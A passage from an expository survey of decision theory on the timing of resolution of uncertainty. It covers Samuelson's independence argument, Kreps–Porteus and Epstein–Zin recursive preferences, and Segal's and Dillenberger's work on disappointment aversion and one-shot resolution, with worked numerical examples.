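| First choice, cautious | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
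| First choice, bold | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second choice, cautious | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second choice, bold | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Morlat reported that many people he thought reasonable took the cautious option in the first choice and the bold option in the second. When death was already about as likely as not, the two options' risks of death seemed very similar to them.

Expected utility does not allow this pattern. In the first choice, both options include a 0.48 chance of 1,000 francs. The second choice is the same, except that the guillotine replaces the 1,000 francs in both options. On Samuelson's view, this branch should not affect a person's choice, because it is the same whichever option she picks. It did affect the choices of Morlat's respondents, and Morlat did not find them unreasonable. The disagreement was about how people should choose. Samuelson himself told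 the conference that the theory was "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real people behave.

In models of saving and investment, the usual version of expected utility adds up the utility of consumption at each date, so a single utility function determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. Suppose her utility is the square root of consumption and she does not discount the future. An even chance of 100 or nothing on one day is as good to her as 25 for sure. Consuming 100 on one day and nothing on the next is as good as consuming 25 on both. She would therefore give up half of her average consumption to avoid the risk, and the same share to avoid the unevenness. A different utility function would change both numbers together, so the usual version cannot represent someone who dislikes risk but does not mind consumption that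 varies over time.

This version of expected utility is the special case of the Epstein–Zin formula in which r and s are equal. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution is then the reciprocal of relative risk aversion, the standard measure of caution about proportional gains and losses. Someone with a risk aversion of 10 must have an elasticity of 0.1. Chew and Epstein report that some researchers hoped that separating elasticity from risk aversion would improve the poor performance of asset-pricing models.

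In Chew and Epstein's example, c is a doctoral student's prepaid month in France, m is his prospects if he has passed, and m′ is his prospects if he has failed. Timing indifference requires him not to care whether he learns his grade before or after the trip. He cannot use the grade to plan a better holiday, but he might want to get the news over with, or he might prefer to spend the month hoping he has passed. Samuelson's argument gives him no reason to be indifferent, because he is not letting one branch affect another and his chance of having passed is the same whenever he finds out.

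A supporter of expected utility could reply that a month of worry in France is not the same consumption as a carefree month there. The two programmes would then have different values of c, and timing indifference would not apply to them. But the same reply can be made about any preference over timing, so anyone who relies on it can no longer test the axiom by observing what people consume and when they hear their news.

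## Keep independence at every stage but drop reduction: Kreps and Porteus

Samuelson's argument supports independence for draws on the same date, but not indifference between an early draw and a late one. Kreps and Porteus assume independence at each date and drop reduction. In their model, a person follows expected utility when comparing risks that resolve at the same time, but she may prefer one resolution date to another even if the odds are identical. If she does, no single utility function over final payoffs can describe her choices.

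### Lotteries built backwards from the last date

An ordinary lottery over consumption streams leaves out when the person learns which one she will get. Kreps and Porteus replace it with a temporal lottery, which they build from the end. At the last date, a temporal lottery is just an amount of consumption. One date earlier, it is an amount of consumption together with a lottery over what happens at the last date, and so on back to the present. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, sets this out as

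D_T = X and Dₜ = X × Δ(Dₜ₊₁),

where X is the set of consumption levels, Dₜ is the set of temporal lotteries that start at date t, and Δ(Dₜ₊₁) is the set of lotteries over Dₜ₊₁.

In Stanca's example, a person consumes 1 today, 5 tomorrow and either 10 or 0 the day after, depending on a fair coin. In one temporal lottery, the coin lands before she consumes the 5, so she already knows by then whether she will get 10 or 0. In another, the coin lands a day later. Both give the streams (1, 5, 10) and (1, 5, 0) with probability one half each. Zhang notes that every lottery over streams comes from at least one temporal lottery and that some come from several.

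In the original theory, a branch can also hold a set of options from which the person will choose later. She values the set only as much as its best option, so options she would not choose add no value. Ergin and Sarver use the same kind of set but let her value flexibility.

In the most general version of the theory, her preferences can depend on her whole payoff history. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren's *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility* omits this dependence to keep the notation manageable. The axioms below compare lotteries that follow the same payoff history.

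### Independence at each date and a link between dates

At every date, the decision maker's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. The substitution axiom adds stage independence at each date. It does not cover a mixture whose draw happens later, so Klibanoff and Ozdenoren describe it as weaker than ordinary independence for anyone who cares about timing.

So far her preferences at different dates could be unrelated. The temporal consistency axiom connects them. In the notation for two-date programmes, where c is today's consumption and m a lottery over tomorrow's, it requires that

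[c, m] ≽ [c, m′] today if and only if m ≽ m′ tomorrow, after she has consumed c.

Temporal consistency involves no coin toss today, so by itself it is weaker than Chew and Epstein's consistency axiom. Combined with substitution, it gives the stronger condition. Suppose she will prefer m to m′ tomorrow. By temporal consistency, she prefers [c, m] to [c, m′] today, and by substitution she still does when a coin toss today gives her only a chance of either programme. This is conditional independence plus the assumption that she keeps her ranking when she reaches the branch.

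### The two-stage form

The value of a compound lottery that pays money only at the end, Q = λ₁T(p₁) + … + λₙT(pₙ), follows in four steps.

1. By independence at the second stage, she ranks sure tickets by expected utility. Write U(p) for the sum of p(x)u(x) over all the prizes of p.
2. At the first stage, the prizes are tickets. By independence at that stage, each ticket has a number w(p), and she ranks compound lotteries by λ₁w(p₁) + … + λₙw(pₙ).
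3. A sure ticket is a compound lottery with one branch, so w ranks the sure tickets too. U and w therefore put the tickets in the same order, which means that w(p) = f(U(p)) for some increasing function f.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives

V(Q) = λ₁f(U(p₁)) + … + λₙf(U(pₙ)).

The value of a compound lottery is thus f of each continuation's expected utility, averaged over the first-stage draw. Because preferences are continuous, f is continuous.

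If she also consumes today, f can depend on what she consumes. Chew and Epstein write the value of [c, m] as Φ(c, U₂(m)), where U₂ is tomorrow's expected utility and Φ increases with U₂. U₂ may also depend on c. The shape of Φ in its second argument can change with c, so their doctoral student could want his grade as soon as possible during an ordinary month at home but prefer not to hear it during the month in France.

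### How curvature determines the preferred date

Take two tickets with expected utilities a and b. If a draw at the first stage decides between them, with probability λ for the first ticket, the compound lottery is worth

λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b).

If the same draw waits until the second stage, she holds one ticket with expected utility λa + (1 − λ)b, which is worth

f(λa + (1 − λ)b).

A function is convex when the first expression is never smaller than the second. So she likes early resolution at least as much as late if f is convex, and late at least as much as early if f is concave. The converse also holds, because every utility level between those of the worst and best prizes is the expected utility of some ticket. A person who never prefers the later draw must therefore have a convex f.

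If f is linear, the two expressions are always equal. Q then has the same value as a sure ticket for the single-stage lottery with Q's final odds. This equality is reduction, and with it the theory becomes ordinary expected utility.

Take the earlier example of a person with square-root utility for late risks and linear utility for early ones. For her f(z) = z², which is convex, and it gives the three reference lotteries the values found before:

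- ½f(10) + ½f(0) = 50 with early resolution,
- ½f(8) + ½f(2) = 34 with gradual resolution,
- f(5) = 25 with late resolution.

An early coin toss for 50 is worth 25 to her, so she would give up half the prize to have the coin tossed at the first stage. Swapping the two utility functions makes f(z) = √z, which is concave. The three lotteries are then worth 25, 45 and 50, and she likes late resolution best.

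In both cases, gradual resolution ranks between early and late resolution, as it must whenever f is convex throughout or concave throughout. A person with a convex f gains when part of the uncertainty moves from the second stage to the first, and gains again when the rest moves too. In Stanca's terms, a person who prefers early resolution also prefers a more informative signal to a less informative one. Dillenberger's student, who wants her grade early but not in pieces, therefore cannot have an f of either shape.

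Within this theory, time neutrality is equivalent to reduction. If a person is indifferent between early and late resolution of every single-stage lottery, f must be linear, so she must also be indifferent to gradual resolution.

An f that is concave in one range and convex in another allows more varied attitudes. Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, describe someone who pays two dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars, mainly for the hope, and who wants that hope to last. The same person might want quick news of a success that is already likely. Suppose f takes the values 0, 4, 5, 7 and 10 at expected utilities of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. With square-root utility for late risks, a 0.2 chance of 100 is worth 4 if it resolves late and 2 if early, but a 0.8 chance is worth 7 late and 8 early. An even chance is worth 5 whether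 it resolves early or late, while the gradual lottery is worth 5.5, so its value no longer lies between the other two.

### Early risks and late risks

The function f relates her attitudes to early and late risks. Her utility function for money is u for risks that resolve late and v(x) = f(u(x)) for risks that resolve early. If f is convex, u is more concave than v, so she is more averse to late risks than to early ones. Any lottery over money then has a certainty equivalent at least as high when it resolves early. Preferring early resolution and being more averse to late risks are the same preference.

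Chew and Epstein measure its strength in probabilities. They ask what late chance of the better continuation would be as good as a given early chance. In the example with f(z) = z², a late chance β of winning 100 is worth 100β². An early even chance is worth 50, so the matching late chance is about 0.71. The odds of winning rise from 1 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, and Chew and Epstein call the proportional increase, here about 1.4, the timing premium. For two continuations whose expected utilities differ by a small amount h, the premium is approximately

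(h/2) × f″/f′.

The ratio f″/f′ measures the curvature of f in the way that economists usually measure risk aversion from the curvature of a utility function.

This premium also gives a way to reach the Kreps–Porteus form without first accepting independence for lotteries at a single date. Chew and Epstein assume continuity, their consistency axiom, and a premium that depends on the two continuations only through how good they will be to the person tomorrow. They prove that she must then follow expected utility tomorrow. With many dates, the same assumptions lead to the Kreps–Porteus form.

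A similar formula can arise for a different reason. Zhang studies people who simplify a risky decision by dealing with one source of risk at a time, working backwards. He finds that their preferences have a form close to that of Kreps and Porteus and lead to similar predictions. So the formula may fit someone's choices between ordinary lotteries because she finds it hard to combine risks, even if she doesn't care when she learns the outcome.

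### The Epstein–Zin formula

Epstein–Zin preferences come from Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*. Written out in full, the recursion is

Vₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^r + β(E[Vₜ₊₁^s])^(r/s)]^(1/r),

where E is the average over what may happen next. As before, β is the weight on the future and 1/(1 − r) is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The third parameter, s, describes the person's attitude to risk, and her relative risk aversion is 1 − s. Both r and s are below 1.

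When r or s is zero, a logarithm replaces the corresponding power. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) explain in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* that 1 − s measures risk aversion for instantaneous gambles over wealth, and for suitable consumption gambles in which all the risk resolves at one instant. Lowering s makes the person more risk averse but does not change how she ranks plans without risk.

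She prefers early resolution when her relative risk aversion is greater than the inverse of her elasticity of substitution, that is, when

1 − s > 1 − r, or s < r.

To see why, rescale her value so that the average in the formula becomes an ordinary expected utility. Let Zₜ = Vₜ^s/s, which ranks plans in the same order as Vₜ, and let z be the average of Zₜ₊₁. The recursion becomes

Φ(c, z) = (1/s)[(1 − β)c^r + β(sz)^(r/s)]^(s/r).

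The second derivative of Φ with respect to z is a positive multiple of r − s, so Φ is convex in z if s < r, concave if s > r, and linear if s = r. The condition then follows from the curvature result.

In a small example, the elasticity is one, so r is zero, and β is one half. With two dates, the value of a plan is the square root of the product of today's consumption and the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's. A person consumes 16 today, and a fair coin decides whether she consumes 36 or 4 tomorrow. The coin is tossed either before or after she consumes today, but she cannot change today's consumption.

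| Relative risk aversion | Value if the coin falls early | Value if the coin falls late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Each plan's value is the amount that would be as good as the plan if she consumed it for certain on both days. With a risk aversion of 2, the certainty equivalent is the harmonic mean. If the coin falls late, tomorrow's consumption is worth 7.2 for sure, so the plan is worth the square root of 16 × 7.2, or about 10.7. If it falls early, she has a plan worth 24 or a plan worth 8, and their harmonic mean is 12.

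### Why separating the two attitudes creates a timing preference

In the example, tomorrow's consumption is nine times as high after a win as after a loss. If the coin is tossed late, she applies her attitude to risk to that whole difference and then combines the result with today's 16. If it is tossed early, the 16 is part of both plans, so the better plan is worth only three times as much as the worse one. An early toss therefore reduces the variation she treats as risk, but it increases the variation she treats as unevenness over time, because she now knows that her consumption will either rise from 16 to 36 or fall from 16 to 4. If she minds risk more than unevenness, she prefers the early toss. If she minds them equally, the two effects cancel out and she is indifferent, as in the usual version of expected utility.

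The same connection holds for any recursive preferences of this kind. Kubler and colleagues cite a corollary in which Kreps and Porteus prove that their recursion becomes expected utility over time when the person is indifferent to timing. The usual additive form of expected utility cannot separate the two attitudes, so an economist who separates them and keeps the Kreps–Porteus recursion must also give the person a preference about timing.

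That preference has no parameter of its own. Once an economist has chosen r from evidence about saving and s from evidence about risk, the person's attitude to timing follows, even without evidence about it. Kubler and colleagues note that Epstein and Zin themselves warned that attitudes to timing seem "intertwined" with the other two. Epstein and colleagues point out that models of long-run risk in asset markets typically set both risk aversion and the elasticity above one. The people in these models always prefer early resolution, and the models can imply that they would pay a great deal for it.

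Stanca partly loosens the connection with a more general recursion,

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + βφ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)]),

in which φ is the utility function for risks to future value. If the coin falls early, the utility of today's consumption is already part of the values at risk, like extra wealth. A person whose φ makes her less averse to a fixed risk as she gets richer therefore has a reason to prefer early resolution. In the Epstein–Zin version φ is a power function, which leaves one parameter to determine both her risk aversion and how quickly it falls with wealth. Stanca uses a wider family of functions, in which an economist can change one with less effect on the other.

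She may prefer early news and still choose a gamble that resolves later. In the earlier choice between a single coin and daily coins, the single coin settles everything at once, but daily coins let good and bad days offset each other. Stanca proves that a person who prefers early resolution at every value of β always prefers the less persistent risk if and only if the relative risk aversion of her φ never falls as value rises. Epstein–Zin preferences meet this condition.

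### How strong is the case?

The best argument for the theory is that it keeps the part of expected utility that Samuelson defended and gives up only the claim that the dates of the draws don't matter. This lets a person have separate attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption, and a discount factor that varies with what she receives. She can still plan by working backwards, which Klibanoff and Ozdenoren count among the main practical advantages.

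Under the theory, the timing of some news cannot matter. Chew and Epstein imagine that the student has finished his doctorate and has an offer from one of two schools he likes equally, but does not yet know which. They expect more people to be indifferent to the timing of this news than to the timing of exam results. Kreps–Porteus preferences require indifference here because the two continuations have the same expected utility, so f gives them the same value. Someone who wanted to know sooner out of curiosity would not fit the theory.

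Kreps and Porteus take the probabilities as given. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren extend the theory to events for which a person has only her own beliefs. She might then prefer one schedule of information to another because she thinks a good outcome is more likely under it, and an observer could mistake this difference in beliefs for a preference about timing. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren therefore add an axiom under which her bets on events, compared with lotteries of known odds, reveal the same beliefs under every schedule.

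Pope and Selten call temporal lotteries a "path-breaking conceptual innovation" but reject the substitution axiom, partly because they consider it epistemically inconsistent. They also argue that the date of resolution should matter less as one outcome becomes almost certain, and that the Kreps–Porteus formula cannot allow this unless timing never matters. The two-stage form does allow it. In the example with f(z) = z², a chance p of winning 100 is worth 100p if it resolves early and 100p² if it resolves late. At p = 0.99 the values are 99 and about 98, and the difference disappears as p approaches one. In the two-stage form, the value of a late lottery is f of an average. The objection would hold if that value were instead an average of utilities on the same scale as the value of an early lottery.

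Interpreting f is harder. Kreps and Porteus suggested in 1979 that it may reflect plans that the model leaves out. Epstein and colleagues argue that anxiety, though it seems a natural explanation, does not fit. A person who dreads waiting wants more compensation for a risk the longer she must live with it. She could therefore turn down a lottery a year before the draw but accept it the day before, which temporal consistency rules out.

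The theory's clearest empirical limit is the common-ratio effect, in which a person chooses A over B but D over C. If all four lotteries resolve at the second stage, applying the increasing function f to their expected utilities cannot change their order, so a person who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. The same holds if they all resolve at the first stage, with v in place of u. Kreps–Porteus preferences can produce the effect only if the dates differ. With square-root utility for late risks and linear utility for early ones, B is worth 2,560 if it resolves late, less than the 3,000 from A, while C and D are worth 750 and 800 if they resolve early. The person then chooses A and D, but only because B resolves later than D.

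Explaining the pattern among lotteries that resolve together requires changing the rule for risk within a single stage. Epstein and Zin's general framework allows this, since it requires a recursion but not expected utility.

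## Keep conditional independence but drop expected utility: recursive non-expected utility

Segal keeps the stage-by-stage valuation but lets the person use a rule other than expected utility at each stage. He gives up reduction, which together with conditional independence would imply expected utility. He did so partly because he read the evidence as showing that people often violate reduction but seem to satisfy conditional independence. Dillenberger later used this approach to connect the common-ratio effect with a dislike of getting news in pieces.

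### One rule for every stage

Segal's representation theorem concerns a person with continuous preferences over two-stage lotteries. She prefers more money to less, accepts time neutrality and satisfies conditional independence if and only if a single continuous function V on single-stage lotteries determines her whole ranking. For Q = λ₁T(p₁) + … + λₙT(pₙ), the value is

V(λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂ + … + λₙeₙ),

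where each eᵢ is the certainty equivalent of pᵢ under V, and the expression in brackets is a lottery over those sums, not their average. The same V prices the tickets and then values the lottery over their prices.

In the running example, someone who chooses A and D still prefers A to B on the branch, so her full ranking is

T(D) ≻ T(C) ∼ C′ ≻ D′.

Reduction fails between D and D′.

Whether she likes or dislikes gradual news in general depends on V, which the theorem leaves almost entirely open.

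### Disappointment aversion

The economist Faruk Gul proposed a simple V in 1991, in a theory of disappointment aversion. With linear utility, the value v of a lottery solves

v = average prize − β × average shortfall below v.

To find the average shortfall, take the distance from v to each prize below it, multiply by the prize's probability and add up. The parameter β measures how much the person minds disappointment, and at zero she cares only about the average prize. If β is 1 and there are two prizes, the formula gives the double-weight rule, so the reference lotteries keep their earlier values:

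- An even chance of 100 in one stage gives v = 50 − 0.5v, so it is worth 33.3, whether it resolves early or late.
- The good ticket g gives v = 80 − 0.2v, so it is worth 66.7.
- The bad ticket b gives v = 20 − 0.8v, so it is worth 11.1.
- Today's coin toss between 66.7 and 11.1 gives v = 38.9 − 0.5(v − 11.1), so the gradual lottery is worth 29.6.

A single draw can disappoint her only once, while in the gradual lottery both today's coin and tomorrow's draw can disappoint her. Good news today also raises her standard for tomorrow's result to 66.7, so losing tomorrow is then a bigger disappointment.

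*The aversion to the sequential resolution of uncertainty* (Palacios-Huerta, 1999) used Gul's preferences to explain why people might want all their uncertainty to resolve at once. Under these preferences, gradual resolution is worse than both early and late resolution, whereas Kreps–Porteus preferences with a convex or concave f always rank it between the two. The formula therefore accounts for Dillenberger's student refusing to hear her marks question by question, but not for her wanting her grade as soon as possible.

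If β is between −1 and 0, the person prefers gradual news instead. At β = −0.5, for example, the even chance of 100 is worth 66.7 when resolved in one stage and 70.4 when resolved gradually.

### The certainty effect and one-shot resolution

Dillenberger defines a preference for one-shot resolution of uncertainty as

T(ρ(Q)) ≽ Q for every Q,

where ρ(Q) is the single-stage lottery with the same final odds as Q. A person with this preference never gains when a one-stage lottery is split into two stages. She would rather learn nothing for now than learn part of the answer.

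His other condition, negative certainty independence, concerns single-stage lotteries only. For every lottery p, sure prize x, lottery q and probability λ,

if T(p) ≽ T(x), then T(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≽ T(λx + (1 − λ)q).

A person may like x partly because it is certain. If she still finds p at least as good as x, mixing each with q cannot make her prefer the mixture containing x, because x is no longer certain. The axiom does allow her to prefer x to p but prefer the mixture containing p to the one containing x. She may therefore choose A and D, but if she chooses B over A, she cannot choose C over D.

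The data fit this restriction fairly well when the prizes are gains. In the original experiment with A, B, C and D, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of 95 people chose A over B and 65% chose D over C. In a later experiment on a closely related pair of choices, 119 of 236 people violated expected utility, but only 16 of them in the direction the axiom forbids. When the prizes are losses, people's usual choices reverse, and the typical pattern is B and C. Dillenberger acknowledges that this reversal, called the reflection effect, conflicts with the axiom.

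He proves that, under Segal's axioms, a person satisfies negative certainty independence if and only if she prefers one-shot resolution. To go from the axiom to the preference, start with the folded-back value of a compound lottery and undo the folding:

1. By conditional independence, she can replace each ticket with its certainty equivalent. By time neutrality, she can then move the remaining draw to the second stage. The compound lottery is therefore as good as a single-stage lottery over the certainty equivalents.
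2. Put the first ticket's own odds back in place of its certainty equivalent. The two are equally good by themselves, so by negative certainty independence the mixture cannot get worse.
3. Do the same for the other tickets. The result is the single-stage lottery with the original final odds, and it is at least as good as the compound lottery.

Under the disappointment rule with β = 1, the gradual lottery starts as an even chance of 66.7 or 11.1, which is worth 29.6. Putting g back in place of 66.7 raises the value to 31.9, and then putting b back in place of 11.1 raises it to 33.3.

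For the converse, suppose the axiom fails for some p, x and q. Then p is at least as good as x, but mixing x with q is better than mixing p with q. The certainty equivalent of p is at least x, so mixing it with q is also better than mixing p with q. Suppose a compound lottery gives a ticket for p with probability λ and otherwise settles q at the first stage. Folding back replaces the ticket with p's certainty equivalent, so the compound lottery has a higher value than its one-stage version, the mixture of p with q. The person therefore prefers gradual resolution in this case.

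The theorem is useful because economists have run far more experiments on one-stage choices than on the timing of news. But choosing A and D shows only that D′ is worse than D. That isn't enough to predict that someone always wants one-shot resolution, because negative certainty independence covers every lottery and every mixture.

### Choosing with several utility functions

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, identify all the continuous preferences that favour more money over less and satisfy negative certainty independence. A person with such preferences behaves as if she had several utility functions and did not know which to use. She values a lottery at the lowest of the certainty equivalents these functions give. If her certainty equivalents for an even chance of $10,000 or nothing range from $3,500 to $4,500, she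 will pay at most $3,500 for it. A sure sum is worth the same under every function, so her caution never lowers its value.

In their version of the running example, the two utility functions are x^0.8 and −exp(−0.0002x). The table adds the staged lottery D′, which first replaces B with its value of 2,904. Each entry is a certainty equivalent.

| Lottery | Power function | Exponential function | Lower of the two |
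|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 3,026 | 2,904 | 2,904 |
| C | 530 | 598 | 530 |
| D | 535 | 583 | 535 |
| D′ | 513 | 583 | 513 |

She chooses A over B and D over C, and she values D′ less than either C or D. In D′, she uses the exponential function to value B and then the power function for the first draw, because each gives the lower value at that stage. In D, she must use one function for the whole lottery. Splitting a lottery into stages lets her use whichever function gives the lowest value at each stage, so all preferences of this kind favour one-shot resolution.

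Disappointment aversion belongs to this class if β is zero or positive. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested negative certainty independence in full, though the certainty effect that motivates it is well supported.

### Rank-dependent utility does not fit

Rank-dependent utility is among the most popular alternatives to expected utility, and the second half of Segal's paper gives new axioms for it. The rule weights each prize according to its rank among the possible prizes. If a person has linear utility and squares her chance of getting at least a given amount, for example, an even chance of 100 is worth 25 to her. The gradual version is worth 19, because she values g at 64 and b at 4.

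With three prizes, the same person can prefer gradual resolution. In a scaled-up version of Dillenberger's counterexample, a ticket gives a 0.707 chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. She values it at 100 × 0.707², or about 50. Suppose a coin toss today decides whether she gets this ticket or 50 for sure. Both outcomes of the toss are worth 50 to her, so the compound lottery is worth 50 when she folds back. If everything resolves in one stage, she faces a 0.354 chance of 100, a 0.5 chance of 50 and a 0.146 chance of nothing. Her chance of getting at least 50 is 0.854 and her chance of getting 100 is 0.354, so this lottery is worth 50 × 0.854² + 50 × 0.354², or about 43.

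Dillenberger shows that every rank-dependent rule has this problem unless it is just expected utility. Suppose p is exactly as good as a sure prize x. Two uses of negative certainty independence give

T(p) ≽ T(λx + (1 − λ)p) ≽ T(x).

The first and last lotteries are equally good, so the mixture in the middle must be as good as both. The counterexample violates this condition, because mixing 50 for sure with a ticket worth 50 gives a lottery worth only 43. An earlier result of David Bell and Peter Fishburn implies that expected utility is the only rank-dependent rule that always meets the condition. Rank-dependent utility can also explain the choice of A and D, so two people who make the same choices in the common-ratio problem may have different preferences about getting news in pieces.

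Smooth rules have a similar difficulty. Dillenberger proves that, among preferences that satisfy betweenness, negative certainty independence and enough smoothness together imply expected utility. Betweenness means that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. Disappointment aversion is not smooth enough for this result to apply, because its formula has a kink at v, below which prizes count as disappointments. An economist who wants to model a preference for one-shot resolution within the betweenness class therefore has to give up the smooth functions that make many models easy to solve.

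### When partial information hurts

Until now the person could only wait between the stages. If she can also act, news may help her choose better. Under expected utility, extra information never makes her worse off, because she can ignore it, and perfect information is best. Dillenberger shows that, under Segal's axioms, other preferences applied stage by stage always make perfect information the best kind if and only if they favour one-shot resolution.

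Perfect information helps such a person because it lets her pick the best action in every state and ends all her uncertainty at once. Partial information helps her plan but leaves some uncertainty for later, so it can be worse for her than no information.

Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her an even chance of winning 100, and she can sell it back for 15 between the stages. She uses the disappointment rule with β = 1.

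- With no information, she keeps the ticket, which is worth 33.3.
- With a partial signal, her chance of winning becomes 0.8 or 0.2. She keeps a ticket worth 66.7 after good news and sells for 15 after bad news. Before the signal, this is worth 32.2.
- With full information, she gets 100 if the ticket wins and sells it for 15 if it loses. This is worth 43.3.

The partial signal improves her decision but leaves her worse off overall. She would turn it down and pay for full information.

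### The price of gradual news

Dillenberger defines the gradual resolution premium as the amount a person would pay to replace a compound lottery with its one-stage version. For the gradual lottery at β = 1, it is 33.3 − 29.6, or about 3.7. This is in addition to the ordinary risk premium of 16.7, which is the average prize of 50 minus the one-stage value of 33.3.

The two premiums need not go together. Someone with a slight aversion to disappointment and a strongly convex utility function can enjoy some risks and still dislike gradual resolution. Dillenberger also constructs an example of someone who is averse to every risk but sometimes prefers gradual resolution.

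With many stages, the premium can take away almost all of a lottery's value. Suppose the player wins 100 if most of an odd number of fair coin tosses come up heads, and she watches every toss. Her chance of winning is one half however many tosses there are. But the disappointment rule makes her value the lottery as if each coin had only a one-third chance of landing heads. The lottery is worth 33.3 to her with one toss, 25.9 with three, 12.2 with eleven and less than 0.1 with 101.

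Dillenberger proves a general version for rules that give the better prize in a two-prize lottery less weight than its probability. Under these rules, any lottery can be split into enough stages to bring its value as close as we like to that of its worst prize. This holds even for some rules that do not always favour one-shot resolution.

He suggests that the premium could help explain why people buy expensive insurance for small items. He cites a newspaper example in which a retailer charged $1.70 a week, or nearly $90 a year, to insure a $90 phone, when a fair price would have been about $9. He left the formal analysis for later work.

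The result also shows that the value of a gamble can depend heavily on what counts as a stage. Someone who watches votes come in on election night could treat each update as a stage or the whole night as one. The axioms don't determine which, but with 101 updates, a stake in the election can be worth a third of the prize or almost nothing, depending on that choice.

### Bets with unknown odds

Segal had earlier used the same recursion for bets with unknown odds. The person treats such a bet as a compound lottery in which the first stage determines the odds and the second determines the prize. Suppose the share of winning balls in an urn is either 0.8 or 0.2, and she considers the two equally likely. To her, a bet on this urn is the gradual lottery, worth 29.6 at β = 1. A bet on an urn known to contain half winning balls is worth 33.3. She therefore avoids the unknown urn, as many people do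 in experiments based on Daniel Ellsberg's work.

*Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse* (Evren, 2017) shows that, in Segal's model, a person is averse to unknown odds whatever her beliefs and the number of outcomes if and only if she satisfies negative certainty independence. The axiom thus links three seemingly unrelated kinds of behaviour: a special liking for certainty, a dislike of gradual news and a dislike of unknown odds.

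Such a tight link also makes the theory easier to refute. Evren notes experiments in which people prefer unknown odds when a gain seems unlikely. In this model, a person who satisfies the axiom would never do so.

### What time neutrality contributes

The equivalence between the certainty effect and one-shot resolution depends on time neutrality, which the proof uses to move the draw over certainty equivalents from the first stage to the second. Without time neutrality, the person may use different rules at the two stages. In the earlier Kreps–Porteus example, she uses linear utility for early risks and square-root utility for late ones. Each rule is expected utility, so each satisfies negative certainty independence. Yet she values the gradual lottery at 34 and late resolution at 25, so she does not prefer one-shot resolution in Dillenberger's sense.

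Dillenberger assumes time neutrality to study gradual resolution separately from any wish for early or late news, though he thinks both attitudes matter in most real situations. In Yoram Halevy's experiment, about 40% of subjects fitted recursive non-expected utility. As a group, they priced early and late resolution roughly equally and gradual resolution lower. V would have to differ between the stages for someone like the anxious student, who wants her grade today but all at once. Her choices among one-stage lotteries would then no longer be enough to predict how she feels about partial news.

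## Keep reduction but drop conditional independence

A person who keeps reduction cares only about the final odds. If her choices between single-stage lotteries depart from expected utility, she has to give up conditional independence. Safra and Segal, in *Large Compound Lotteries*, compare two ways to evaluate a compound lottery: multiplying out the odds, and replacing each inner lottery with its certainty equivalent. They find that outside expected utility, the two methods never produce the same ranking of compound lotteries, and add that it isn't obvious which one to use.

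### How the other branches matter

Someone who keeps reduction and chooses A and D must rank D′ above C′. So she prefers B to A on the branch, although she would choose A over B outright.

Let λ be the chance that the first draw gives her the ticket, and suppose she otherwise gets nothing. After she multiplies out the odds, under the disappointment rule with β = 1, the lottery that holds A is worth 3,000λ/(2 − λ) and the one that holds B is worth 3,200λ/(2 − 0.8λ). She therefore wants the ticket to be A if λ is above one half and B if it is below, and she is indifferent at one half.

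Her choice also depends on the prize on the other branch. If λ stays at 0.25 but the other branch pays 3,000 instead of nothing, choosing A on the first branch gives her 3,000 for sure. With B, she has a 0.05 chance of nothing, and the whole lottery is worth about 2,905 to her. She now prefers A, even though her chance of reaching the first branch has not changed. She likes A for its certainty, which has little value when the whole lottery will probably leave her with nothing, as in the original problem.

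Suppose she chooses D′ and wins the first draw, so she now holds B. If she ignores the risk she has already borne, she will want to swap B for A. Mark Machina proposed that she still takes that risk into account, in which case she need not want to swap.

### Lifetime utility first, then risk

Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, develop this position for a person who consumes at every date, with no last date. She ranks sure consumption streams by discounted utility, so each uncertain plan gives her a probability distribution over lifetime utility. Their axiom of ordinal dominance requires her to find one plan at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of lifetime utility. Two plans with the same distribution of lifetime utility are therefore equally good to her, regardless of when she learns the outcome.

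Chew and Epstein prove that ordinal dominance and recursivity together imply the standard discounted form of expected utility. The proof also assumes continuity and a ranking that does not change when all consumption rises in the same proportion. The standard form cannot separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to uneven consumption, so they had to weaken one of the two axioms.

They chose recursivity partly because it is closely related to independence, the axiom that most theorists of single-stage choice had blamed. This is a weak reason, since we cannot tell from single-stage choices which axiom has failed. They also noted that Epstein and Zin had already explored the other approach, and thought both were worth pursuing.

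In place of recursivity they assume stationarity, which for sure consumption c₀ today and c₁ tomorrow requires

(c₀, c₁, p) ≽ (c₀, c₁, p′) if and only if (c₁, p) ≽ (c₁, p′),

where p and p′ are lotteries over everything after tomorrow. The person may therefore want to revise a plan, but only if consumption at some intermediate date was uncertain when she made it.

She then values consumption by applying a rule V to the distribution of lifetime utility, f(c₀) + βf(c₁) + β²f(c₂) and so on. The function f determines how readily she shifts consumption between dates, and V determines her attitude to risk. If every possible lifetime utility rises by the same amount, stationarity requires V to rise by that amount too. This rules out separating the two attitudes more simply, by taking the expected value of a concave function of lifetime utility.

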